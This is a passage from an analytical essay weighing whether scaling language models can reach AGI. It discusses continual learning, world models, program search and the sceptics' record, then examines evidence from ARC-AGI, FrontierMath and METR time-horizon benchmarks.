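4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts that confirmation will take about ten minutes and succeed nine times out of ten.
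5. It plans with this model, and decides to confirm the number before billing Lyon but not before a small cash sale.

The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* explains that the agent builds more abstract features from the ones that help it plan. In time it might form the idea of an awkward customer, as the clerk did by Friday. Every part of the system keeps learning, and each weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. The agent starts with no knowledge of any particular world.

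OaK is still a plan. When Sutton presented it in 2025, he considered it out of reach until networks could learn continually and reliably. In 2026 he told the investors it was within reach. By then he and Javed had left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*.

Sutton and Javed want to build a mind with a trillion parameters that learns in real time and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology, since just keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton replies that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20. If efficiency doubled every two years instead, it would improve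 only 32-fold in ten years. Sutton and Javed also don't claim to have a 2,000-watt version yet.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. One weakness is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first observed in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer notes some evidence that larger language models may suffer from it more.

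A network can learn two tasks if it trains on them together, but if it trains on one after the other, its performance on the earlier task collapses. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) points out that the network has room for both tasks, and loses the earlier one because ordinary training fits the weights only to the current data. Erden prefers the name "destructive adaptation" to "forgetting", because forgetting suggests that unused knowledge slowly fades.

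Learning a new fact can make a model wrong about an old one, even if it has only three weights. Suppose a model predicts how many weeks customers take to pay by adding up the weights that apply to them: one for all French customers, one for Lyon only and one for Marseille only. Customers in Lyon pay after two weeks, which the model predicts correctly with a French weight of 1 and a Lyon weight of 1. It then learns that customers in Marseille pay after three weeks. Ordinary training divides the correction equally, raising the French weight from 1 to 2 and the Marseille weight from 0 to 1. This corrects the prediction for Marseille but raises the one for Lyon to three weeks. Keeping the French weight at 1 and raising the Marseille weight to 2 would have made both predictions right.

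The simplest fix, replay, stores old examples and mixes them with new ones. Erden objects that a system that learns for years has to store and repeat more and more examples. Many other fixes depend on knowing where one task ends and the next begins, but everyday experience doesn't mark those boundaries.

Developers can also update a released model by averaging over many examples. Cursor, a code editor, updates the weights of its autocomplete model with large batches of data from many users, which Javed accepts as continual learning. But a user who wants to teach her own copy something unusual has only a single stream of examples. Javed says that updating the whole model on each example damages what it already knows.

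Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" and would begin by giving each weight its own step size. With a tiny step for the French weight and a normal one for the Marseille weight, the model above would reach almost exactly the right values. The model would also have to learn the step sizes. A typical method raises a weight's step size when successive errors push the weight the same way and lowers it when they push it back and forth. Alternating invoices from Lyon and Marseille would push the French weight back and forth, so its step size would shrink. Javed adds that a network has to learn its step sizes from the start of training, along with its knowledge, so developers could not apply the cure to an existing language model and would have to pay to train a new one.

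### Loss of plasticity

A network that learns for a long time can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Sutton and their colleagues described this problem, called loss of plasticity, in *Nature* in 2024. Training starts from random weights, which give the network's units a variety of responses to build on, and Sutton says that training gradually uses up this variety. For example, a common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Its weights can drift so far that it outputs zero for everything. Small changes to the weights then no longer affect the result, so ordinary training stops adjusting them.

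The remedy in the *Nature* paper is continual backpropagation, which works like ordinary training but keeps adding new units with random weights. Most of them may be useless, but training builds on those that help. Sutton wants to combine this with learned step sizes. The combination has to balance new learning against existing knowledge, because small steps that protect old knowledge also slow new learning, and new units may disturb what the network already does well.

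An experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues suggests how hard it is for a deep network to keep learning. Their agent observed only its own actions. To score well, it had to keep choosing actions that its predictor had not yet learned to anticipate but could. A deep network with ReLU units could not sustain this, and its actions had no predictable structure. A deep network with purely linear units succeeded by producing a slowly changing wave of actions. Adding layers to the linear network raised its score a great deal, while widening them helped only a little.

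The linear network that went on learning was far too simple for most of what frontier models do, because any number of linear layers can compute only what a single one could. The task was also artificial, so the failure of the ReLU network does not show that a large language model would fail in the same way at a real job.

### What a learner starts with

Much of Sutton's case rests on how animals learn. Squirrels learn without going to school, he says, and no animal learns from examples of how its muscles should twitch. But a squirrel doesn't start from nothing, because evolution shaped its eyes, reflexes and ways of learning over hundreds of millions of years. A machine may need a substitute for evolution, and pretraining is an obvious candidate.

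Evolution can have taught people only so much. The human genome can hold at most about 800 megabytes, less than a thousandth of what a trillion weights take up at one byte each, so most of an adult's knowledge must come from somewhere else. But 800 megabytes is plenty for an excellent learning algorithm and some useful instincts. That supports Sutton's emphasis on algorithms, and it also means Oak Lab is trying to design in a few years something that evolution took a very long time to produce.

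Lin raised a similar objection about culture. He said the human brain has hardly changed in 10,000 years, yet at school he took in 10,000 years of knowledge much faster than he could have worked it out himself. Javed agreed that an agent should learn from human culture as part of its experience. He accepts any amount of pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards. Sutton also sees no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning, though he says that in practice people who value one have tended to neglect the other.

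This concession makes the position more plausible but also much closer to that of the laboratories its proponents criticize. If a pretrained model is the best starting point, learning from experience adds to scale rather than replacing it. Javed still maintains that adding it requires a new foundation model with different algorithms. If a laboratory enables an existing model to learn from experience and retain what it learns, he will have been wrong about that, even if he is right that weights must change.

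### Breadth

No system built around lifelong experience comes close to the breadth of a frontier language model. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL programs mastered Go, poker and StarCraft but did not move beyond closed games to open-ended problems with unclear rewards. Researchers turned to human data because it offered far more breadth. Silver and Sutton think agents that use computers as people do can now combine this breadth with learning from experience.

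In the interview, Sutton put language at "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence" but did not explain the figure. He also said that no system in the field learns a model of the world and then plans with it, though he suspected there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, which Silver helped develop, is a counterexample because it learned models of games and planned with them. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstractions it has discovered itself, is easier to defend because MuZero planned one move at a time.

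Javed expects the new methods to do worse than current ones at first, and thinks the big laboratories cannot accept this because they have products to sell. He may be right, but a defender of any unsuccessful method could make the same argument. Other researchers are pursuing similar ideas. Fortune (2026) describes several new companies working on continuous learning, including Adaption Labs and Core Automation, and reports that Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence.

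Breadth is a poor early test of whether lasting learning matters. A fairer test would be to give two copies of the same system the same job for six months, with one copy's weights frozen. If the frozen copy kept good notes and did just as well, firms would have little reason to want weights that change, however large the world is. If the learning copy pulled further ahead each month, it would be hard to argue that notes are an adequate substitute.

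## The case that something is missing

Sutton and Javed, like some other critics of scale, say what they want to add to today's systems. Critics like these can test their ideas by building systems around them. Others say only that something is missing, or probably is. That claim is easier to believe, because it would be true if any one of many ideas turned out to be necessary, but it is also much harder to test.

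### World models

LeCun thinks the missing ingredient is a world model, and he objects to how language models make predictions. A language model predicts raw data, and it can represent uncertainty by assigning a probability to every possible next token. This is harder with video, because nobody can list every possible next frame. A model that predicts every pixel may also waste computation on unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree.

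A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of the data instead. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, trained such a system on more than a million hours of video with parts hidden. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into lists of numbers called representations. Another, the predictor, uses these to guess the representations of the hidden parts. Training adjusts both networks to minimise this error:

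‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

x is the video with parts missing, y is the full video, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. Δ identifies the missing parts for the predictor, and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes slowly because its weights are a running average of E's.

If the encoder turned every video into the number 7, the predictor could always output 7, and the error would be zero although the system had learned nothing. To prevent this, Assran and colleagues take the targets from the copy, which training does not adjust directly. A language model can't reach zero error this way, because its weights don't affect what the next word was.

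*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes JEPA as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning, in which the encoder can ignore whatever is unpredictable. This is risky because some unpredictable things matter. A driver can usually ignore the colour of the next car, but needs to consider that a child might run out from behind it.

A world model must also predict the results of actions. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, with records of how the arms moved. The predictor uses the current view and a proposed action to predict the representation of the next frame. Given an image of the goal, the robot's software uses the predictor to compare sequences of actions, chooses one whose predicted result is close to the goal, and plans again as the arm moves. In two laboratories that had contributed no training data,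 arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere, without rewards or training for the task.

This is a success for a world model, but the task was modest and the planner relied on intermediate goals that it did not generate itself. Transformer reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend such models to abstract cause and effect, which might help a system plan how to enter a new market. Success at moving a cup is weak evidence that the models can be extended in this way.

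Part of V-JEPA 2's performance also came from scale. Increasing the dataset from 2 million to 22 million videos raised its average score on six tests by 1 point, and a larger model added another 1.5. LeCun's approach may therefore need as much computation as the approach he rejects.

Like LeCun, Hassabis thinks AGI will need a world model, which is still missing, but he disagrees with LeCun about how to build it. He expects to get there partly with video generators such as Google's Veo, which produce pixels. In January 2026 he told Alex Kantrowitz, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that a system able to generate a realistic scene has picked up some intuitive physics.

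### Programs and symbols

For Chollet, the missing ingredient is a search over programs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he suggested that a solver for his ARC puzzles might look for a short program that turns each example input into the matching output, then run it on the test input. A short program that fits three examples exactly is often a good guess at the rule, so the solver may need very few examples.

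Searching for the right program is hard because there are so many possible programs. A language with 50 basic operations allows about 312 million programs of five steps, and about 10^17 of ten steps. A computer that checked a million programs a second would need around 3,000 years to try all the ten-step ones. Chollet therefore wants a neural network to guide the search. If the network could narrow the choice at each step from 50 operations to 3, only 59,049 ten-step programs would remain, and the computer could check them in a tenth of a second. But the network would have to make good guesses about unfamiliar puzzles, and it is doubtful whether neural networks can do that.

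Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which store facts and rules explicitly. A billing program that contains the rule "if a customer requires an order number, include it" applies that rule as reliably to its ten-thousandth customer as to its first. But somebody has to supply the rules. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors for hundreds of if-then rules and used them to build a program that diagnosed infections. The program lacked whatever the doctors could not put into words. A billing program built this way would likewise lack a clerk's sense of which customers are awkward.

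Systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods have already done well. Hassabis calls AlphaGo and AlphaFold hybrids, and AlphaGo chose its moves with neural networks and a tree search. A language model that writes and runs a short program to add up an invoice also combines a network with symbols. If Marcus can count every such system as a success for his approach, his position is as hard to refute as a scale hypothesis under which every tool counts as scale. As with stored notes, which view a system supports depends largely on whether the model writes the symbolic part itself or engineers supply it.

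### Ingredients without a name

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He likened them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He and Patel expect a student who does very well after only 100 hours to have the better career. Sutskever believes that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything.

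Sutskever discussed one possible improvement, making more use of predicted future reward, as in Sutton's temporal-difference learning. But he thinks it would only make reinforcement learning faster. He considers people's ability to generalise more fundamental, and says he has opinions about the principle behind it but can't discuss them freely. His company may therefore have a candidate for the missing ingredient that outsiders can't examine.

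He also gave a more ordinary explanation for part of the problem. Developers may choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on, so the models do better on tests than in real work. If so, choosing better tasks might close some of the gap without any new principle.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, looks for the missing piece in the human cortex. His *Foom & Doom 1* revisits the old scenario in which a small team builds a system that rapidly becomes superintelligent. He thinks that the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which nobody yet understands, and that a kind of AI very different from language models could use the same methods. The genome is too small to hold a very complicated design, and evolution had little time to change the brain after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same brain later invented farming,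 science and computers, which had no obvious use on the savannah.

One objection is that brains achieve this only after years of upbringing among other people. Byrnes replies that children who grow up together without a grammatical language to copy will create one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua. This suggests that people are powerful learners, but evolution may have prepared them for language in particular. Even if Byrnes is right about the cortex, his argument identifies another possible route to AGI and doesn't show that the present one fails.

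Hassabis is less certain that anything is missing. He told Kantrowitz that "maybe" AGI needs one or two more big breakthroughs and that, if pushed, he would lean towards thinking so. His candidates include continual learning, better memory and long-term planning. According to an unsigned summary of another interview, published by Stellar Moments, he gives even odds that transformers, the networks behind language models, will be enough on their own. The summary also quotes him saying that fewer than five breakthroughs may remain. He is sure that large models will be a key component and rejects LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

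How much is missing also depends on the definition of AGI, and Hassabis's is demanding. He requires a system that could produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, and that also has the physical skill of an athlete. Today's systems could lack several ingredients needed to meet that definition and still need nothing new to do most office work.

In 2026 Altman said he would bet that "there is another new architecture to find", as big an advance as the transformer was over the LSTM, an earlier network that processes text in sequence. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus took this as an admission that AGI requires a new architecture. But an architecture can be a great improvement without being necessary. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that in the same talk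 Altman told students that anyone then in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI.

At another Stanford event, Altman said that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. Marcus is therefore wrong to treat him as a convert, although Altman did add that the models "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that need good judgment.

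### How much experience people need

The main evidence for an unknown ingredient is that people seem to learn from much less experience than machines do. Rough figures for three abilities illustrate the gap.

| Ability | A person's experience | A machine's experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | About 146 million words by age 20, at 20,000 a day | 22 trillion tokens for the smaller K2-Horizon models | About 100,000 |
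| Driving | 1,500 miles, or 50 hours at 30 miles an hour | More than 200 million miles for Waymo | More than 130,000 |
| Vision | About 93,000 waking hours by age 16 | More than 1 million hours of video for V-JEPA 2 | More than 10 |

The person's figures for words, speed and waking hours are assumptions, and none of the rows compares the person and the machine at equal performance. Language models know about far more subjects than any 20-year-old. Waymo's cars kept adding miles long after they could drive, so their total mileage is much more than they needed to learn. But V-JEPA 2 had ten times a teenager's visual experience and still understands much less of what it sees. The ratios for language and driving are so large that a substantial gap would probably remain after any fair correction, but they don't measure the size of that gap.

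These comparisons also leave out evolution. Babies only minutes old prefer to look at shapes arranged like a face, a preference they have hardly had time to learn. If we count our ancestors' experience over hundreds of millions of years, people may not look efficient at all. But that experience reached us through the genome, so we could equally count it as the small amount of data the genome holds. The choice changes the comparison enormously, and neither way of counting is obviously correct.

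Sutskever tries to avoid this problem by considering recent skills. He accepts that evolution may explain our vision and movement, and recalls that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive. But our distant ancestors did no algebra and wrote no computer programs. He argues that if people still learn these things quickly and reliably, they probably have a better general method of learning. The argument is good but not conclusive, because a programmer relies on language, planning and a sense of cause and effect, all of which may be much older than programming.

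If pretraining stands in for both evolution and childhood, a fairer comparison would count only the experience each learner needs afterward to learn a new skill. Sutskever grants that pretraining is meant to fill both roles, though he sees big differences. By this count, V-JEPA 2 needed about as many hours with robot arms as a Florida teenager needs in a car, although the teenager learns a much harder skill. Astra solved most levels of ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than the typical human tester. These are short tasks with clear goals, so the result may be very different for a job that takes months to learn.

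### A single example

People are the only kind of general intelligence we can study, so it is hard to tell which of their features a machine would need. If birds were the only flying animals we had seen, we could not know whether flight required feathers. We know it doesn't because bats and insects fly without them. People have bodies and emotions, live in societies and learn throughout their lives, and any of these features could be essential to general intelligence or an accident of our history.

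In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, proposes 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawing on AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is symbol grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. He tries to keep only constraints that are necessary for any general intelligence, not just the human kind, and requires each to have support from at least two independent research traditions.

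It is right to ask whether grounding is necessary, but this is hard to establish. We would have to know that every system without grounding must fail at some range of tasks, and we can't learn that by studying people. Agreement between anthropologists, lawyers and economists also helps less than it seems to, because they all study the same species and so don't provide a second example.

Bakshi also concludes that no single technical advance can produce AGI, because the constraints belong to different levels of description and one level can't be reduced to another. The conclusion doesn't follow. Chess strategy can't be reduced to electronics in his sense, since people and many kinds of machine can carry out the same plan, but a faster chip still improves a chess program's strategy. One advance in computation could likewise help a system meet several of Bakshi's constraints at once.

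Language models are something like a second example, though an incomplete one. Before they existed, it was reasonable to believe that only a creature with a body could write a coherent essay. Whenever a machine gains an ability without some human feature, we learn that the feature isn't necessary for that ability, though it may still be necessary for others. Sutskever describes a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. He could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks. Emotion apparently matters when people make decisions, but this case doesn't tell us whether a machine would need it.

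Humans show that general intelligence is physically possible. Sutskever treats this as proof that machines can learn as well as people do, but he cautions that human neurons may do more computation than we think, which could make matching them more difficult.

### Earlier changes of method

The history of the field is another reason to expect that something is missing. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, which learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections. By 1971 most researchers preferred hand-written rules. Deep learning later replaced the rules, and within deep learning the transformer replaced the LSTM. Today's leading method may be replaced too.

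These discoveries did not need enormous computers. Sutskever points out that AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning famous, ran on two graphics chips, and that no single experiment in the original transformer work used more than 64. He thinks the success of scaling led everyone to do the same thing, leaving more companies than ideas. Chollet has blamed OpenAI in particular, saying it "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

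Recognising that an idea is important may take more computation than finding it. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after researchers had tested it with more and more computation, and asked how a small laboratory with 50 ideas would know which one mattered. Sutskever answered that his company has enough computation to prove that an idea works, because it doesn't have to serve customers.

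The historical argument is also biased, because it counts the new ingredients that turned out to matter and leaves out those that experts thought essential until machines managed without them, such as a human understanding of chess. The perceptron's history can even support the case for scale, since its descendants succeeded once they had far more layers, data and computing power. But the change from LSTMs to transformers brought more than speed. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted the early words of a passage about as well as transformers did, but could not match them on later words. A new architecture could bring a similar improvement in something that today's models do badly.

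### The sceptics' record

Critics of language models have often predicted that the models would never do some particular thing, and some of these predictions have clearly failed. In January 2022 LeCun told Lex Fridman that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. By 2023 language models could explain what happens to the object. LeCun can still make the weaker claim that describing what will happen is different from predicting it well enough to act, and language models still can't drive a car.

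Chollet expected that larger language models would not solve his ARC puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did very well on the first set. Chollet called it a breakthrough, but suggested that o3 worked by searching through possible chains of reasoning, which he regarded as programs written in ordinary language. If he was right about how o3 worked, he had correctly identified what earlier language models lacked. But in that case OpenAI had added it by training a language model further, so it gives no reason to abandon language models.

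Whether Marcus's predictions were right depends on what he meant by them. In 2022 he said that deep learning was "hitting a wall". *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) argued that pure scaling had failed. He noted that Grok 3 had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but still invented an earthquake in Montana and could not label the parts of a bicycle. He wrote that letting models reason for longer was "probably not enough" either, because it worked mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can check the answers. He also expected "a major correction, possibly soon" in the industry's finances, but none had come by October 2026.

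Marcus was wrong if by "the wall" he meant that models would soon stop improving. According to Altman, an OpenAI model has since disproved a mathematical conjecture that people had long been unable to settle. But the industry's turn to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning fits Marcus's view well if he meant only that larger pretraining runs would not be enough. In 2026 he wrote that scaling would not lead to AGI, "and it hasn't". That is true by most definitions, but it doesn't show that scaling won't lead to AGI later.

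Sceptics often reply that a model has passed a test without having the ability, which can be checked by rewording the questions. Bakshi describes research in which GPT-4 matched or beat people on most tests of understanding what others think, and other research in which models did much worse when the experimenters reworded the questions. The sceptics' reply is reasonable in such a case, but it becomes an excuse if the model also passes the reworded test and they still make no new prediction.

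Supporters of scale have made bad predictions too. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, declared in May 2022 that "The Game is Over!" and that only scaling remained to be done. In 2024 Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Neither side has forecast well enough for us to treat its confidence as strong evidence.

### Evidence for an unnamed ingredient

Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that scale is enough and a 50% chance that an unknown ingredient is missing. Sceptics point to four abilities, and she gives each a 70% chance of appearing within three years if scale is enough, but only 30% if something is missing. If all four appear in that time, and they are independent, the result favours scale by about 30 to 1, and her belief in a missing ingredient should fall from 50% to about 3%.

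Now suppose she says instead that the missing ingredient might affect anything, and gives each ability a 70% chance of appearing whether or not the ingredient is missing. Her belief then stays at 50% whether all four abilities appear or none does. A belief in something unknown can survive every success of language models this way, but then their failures don't support it either.

A sceptic can do better by predicting how quickly models will learn. Researchers could give each new generation of models an unfamiliar job and count the corrections it needs before it works as well as a person. If the count stayed far above a person's while compute grew a hundredfold, larger models would seem to lack something that people have. If it fell steadily towards a person's, scale would be supplying whatever was missing. Given his doubt about a hundredfold increase, Sutskever should expect something like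 the first result.

If several laboratories with different data and training tasks all got stuck on the same abilities, that would suggest something is missing. A general slowdown would be weaker evidence, because poor data, badly chosen training tasks or a shortage of money could also cause one.

Researchers could also find the missing ingredient. If a new method learned language as well as a 20-year-old from 150 million words, that would show that today's training lacks something valuable. The ingredient might still not be necessary for AGI, since current methods could reach it with far more data. To show that it was necessary, critics would have to argue that no amount of data could replace it, and they can't make that argument about an ingredient they haven't described.

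## Does more compute help on unfamiliar problems?

People who think scale is enough and people who think something is missing can both expect test scores to keep rising, but they disagree about whether the gains will extend to problems unlike those in the training data. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If these models handle new kinds of tasks well, reason about causes and complete long, multi-step problems, that would support the scale hypothesis. If they stall or remain brittle, it becomes more likely that today's methods lack something.

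The test is sensible but hard to carry out. Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders can't tell which models cost more than $10 billion to train. An expensive new model also tends to have better data, more reinforcement learning and better software than the last one, so its success would not show that the extra compute was the cause. And a model can get better at long tasks without getting better at unfamiliar ones.

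### Puzzles designed to be new

Chollet's ARC puzzles are the best-known attempt to test reasoning on problems that nobody could have practised. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets, ARC-AGI-1 from 2019 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-1 the rule may be as simple as "objects fall down". One ARC-AGI-2 puzzle requires the solver to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole that matches its shape.

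Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public on candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2. They paid each person $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per solved puzzle. Occupation, mathematical background and experience with puzzles had no clear relationship with performance, which suggests that special knowledge doesn't help. The typical solution took 2.2 minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a longer average of about 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

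ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but this means only that at least two testers solved each puzzle. Individual attempts succeeded 75% of the time if every puzzle counts equally, and 66% of the time if every attempt at a test grid counts equally. A model that scores 90% is worse than the testers as a group but better than the average tester, who was working under time pressure.

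Larger models alone made little progress on these puzzles. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up base language models by a factor of more than 10,000, yet the best ARC-AGI-1 score by any method reached only about 34%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored up to 88% on the same test. But the version OpenAI released scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise.

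Fourteen months later, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Small teams caught up soon afterwards. The best entry in the 2026 public contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Contest entries must run offline under tight limits on computation.

### What accuracy costs

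Some of the earlier gains came from spending much more on each puzzle.

| System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, less computation | ARC-AGI-1 | 76% | $200 |
| o3 preview, more computation | ARC-AGI-1 | 88% | $20,000 |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
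| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (Knoop, 2025). The estimated costs for o3 imply that each additional puzzle it solved with more computation cost about $165,000. Poetiq, a company that builds software around other companies' models, solved each additional puzzle for about $131. Its software has the model propose a solution, check it against the example pairs and try again. Human testers earned roughly $13 per solved grid.

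Extra computation also helps less as more is added. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models think for longer, and Opus 5 gained only two points on ARC-AGI-2 when moved from high to maximum effort. Sometimes the extra thinking is unnecessary. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on it.

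### Practice for the test

ARC puzzles may no longer be unfamiliar to the models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think called the digit 3 "green" and the digit 6 "magenta" while it reasoned. ARC uses these colours for those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The model had presumably seen many ARC puzzles in training.

The official test puzzles are not public, so the model may not have seen them. Chollet and colleagues think a model can still overfit to a secret test if the public practice puzzles are similar enough. They don't know how much this raised the scores, or whether any developer did it on purpose. The contest results make leaked answers a less likely explanation, because the entries ran offline on a test that commercial models had never received. But the contest teams may also have trained their models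 heavily on the format. The 2025 winner, for instance, generated large numbers of artificial training puzzles.

Changing the test format gives some idea of how far the skill extends. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 scored within about two points of each other on ARC-AGI-2, but on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 they scored 7.8% and 30.2% respectively. Part of this gap comes from memory settings rather than reasoning. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% on the public games with one set of memory settings and 38.3% with another.

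The games also give a little evidence about causal reasoning, which the other tests barely measure. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the two models could tell which action had produced a change but often failed to infer the general rule behind it. They also mistook new games for ones they knew. Later models did much better on the games, so these failures were not a fixed limit, but a higher score doesn't show which failure went away.

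### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI, which runs it, designed the hardest set, Tier 4, to resemble research. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 as solving 34 of 41 private problems (82.93%) a year later. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of 41 (97.6%).

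The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model can't get credit for a problem if the official answer is wrong, so the early scores were probably too low. But the correction can't explain the rise. Even if 42% of Tier 4 had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% would mean the model solved only about 9% of the rest.

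Familiarity is harder to rule out. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems. Even a new problem may be solvable with a known technique, and a model trained on most of published mathematics has been exposed to more techniques than any mathematician.

Unsolved problems avoid the first difficulty, because there is no known answer to leak. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many of them still open. In January 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who follows attempts to solve them with AI, reported that AI tools had solved number 728 more or less on their own. He added that similar results, proved by similar methods, were already in the literature, so the proof was new but not very far from the models' training data. Successes also attract more publicity than failures, so a list of solved problems doesn't show much about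 how often a model succeeds.

### Longer tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It first times skilled people on a collection of tasks, most of them in software, and then lets the model try them. Longer tasks are usually harder for models, so METR fits a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, and the model itself may take much less.

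METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Sarma and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but estimates for the more recent trend range from three to four months.

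METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks because too few of them are that long. Suppose it had only ten 24-hour tasks, and a model solved five of them. On those results alone, the model's estimated horizon would be 24 hours. If it happened to solve one more, the estimate would rise to 36 hours with β at 1. METR needs many more long tasks to measure stronger models properly, and paying skilled people to spend days on each one is expensive.

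These results support scale on the third part of Sarma and colleagues' test, because models now complete much longer tasks than they used to. But the tasks have clear instructions and results that METR can score. The people whose times define task length know the field but not the particular project, and someone who had worked on it for a year would often be faster.

### Dividing the credit

We can't tell from these scores how much of the progress came from scale. The most careful attempts to find out have been about prediction, not unfamiliar problems. In 2024 Anson Ho and his colleagues compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that better algorithms had halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every eight months. They concluded that increases in compute had still contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms had.

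A year later Hans Gundlach and his colleagues tried to trace the gain from algorithms, about 22,000-fold by Ho's estimate. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the change from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute.

If a method helps more at larger scale, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between the method and the compute. Suppose a small model scores 10 with an old method and 12 with a new one, while a large model scores 20 with the old method and 50 with the new one. If we add the compute first, it contributes 10 points and the method contributes 30. If we add the method first, it contributes 2 points and the compute contributes 38. Both calculations are correct, so people can choose the one that better supports their argument.

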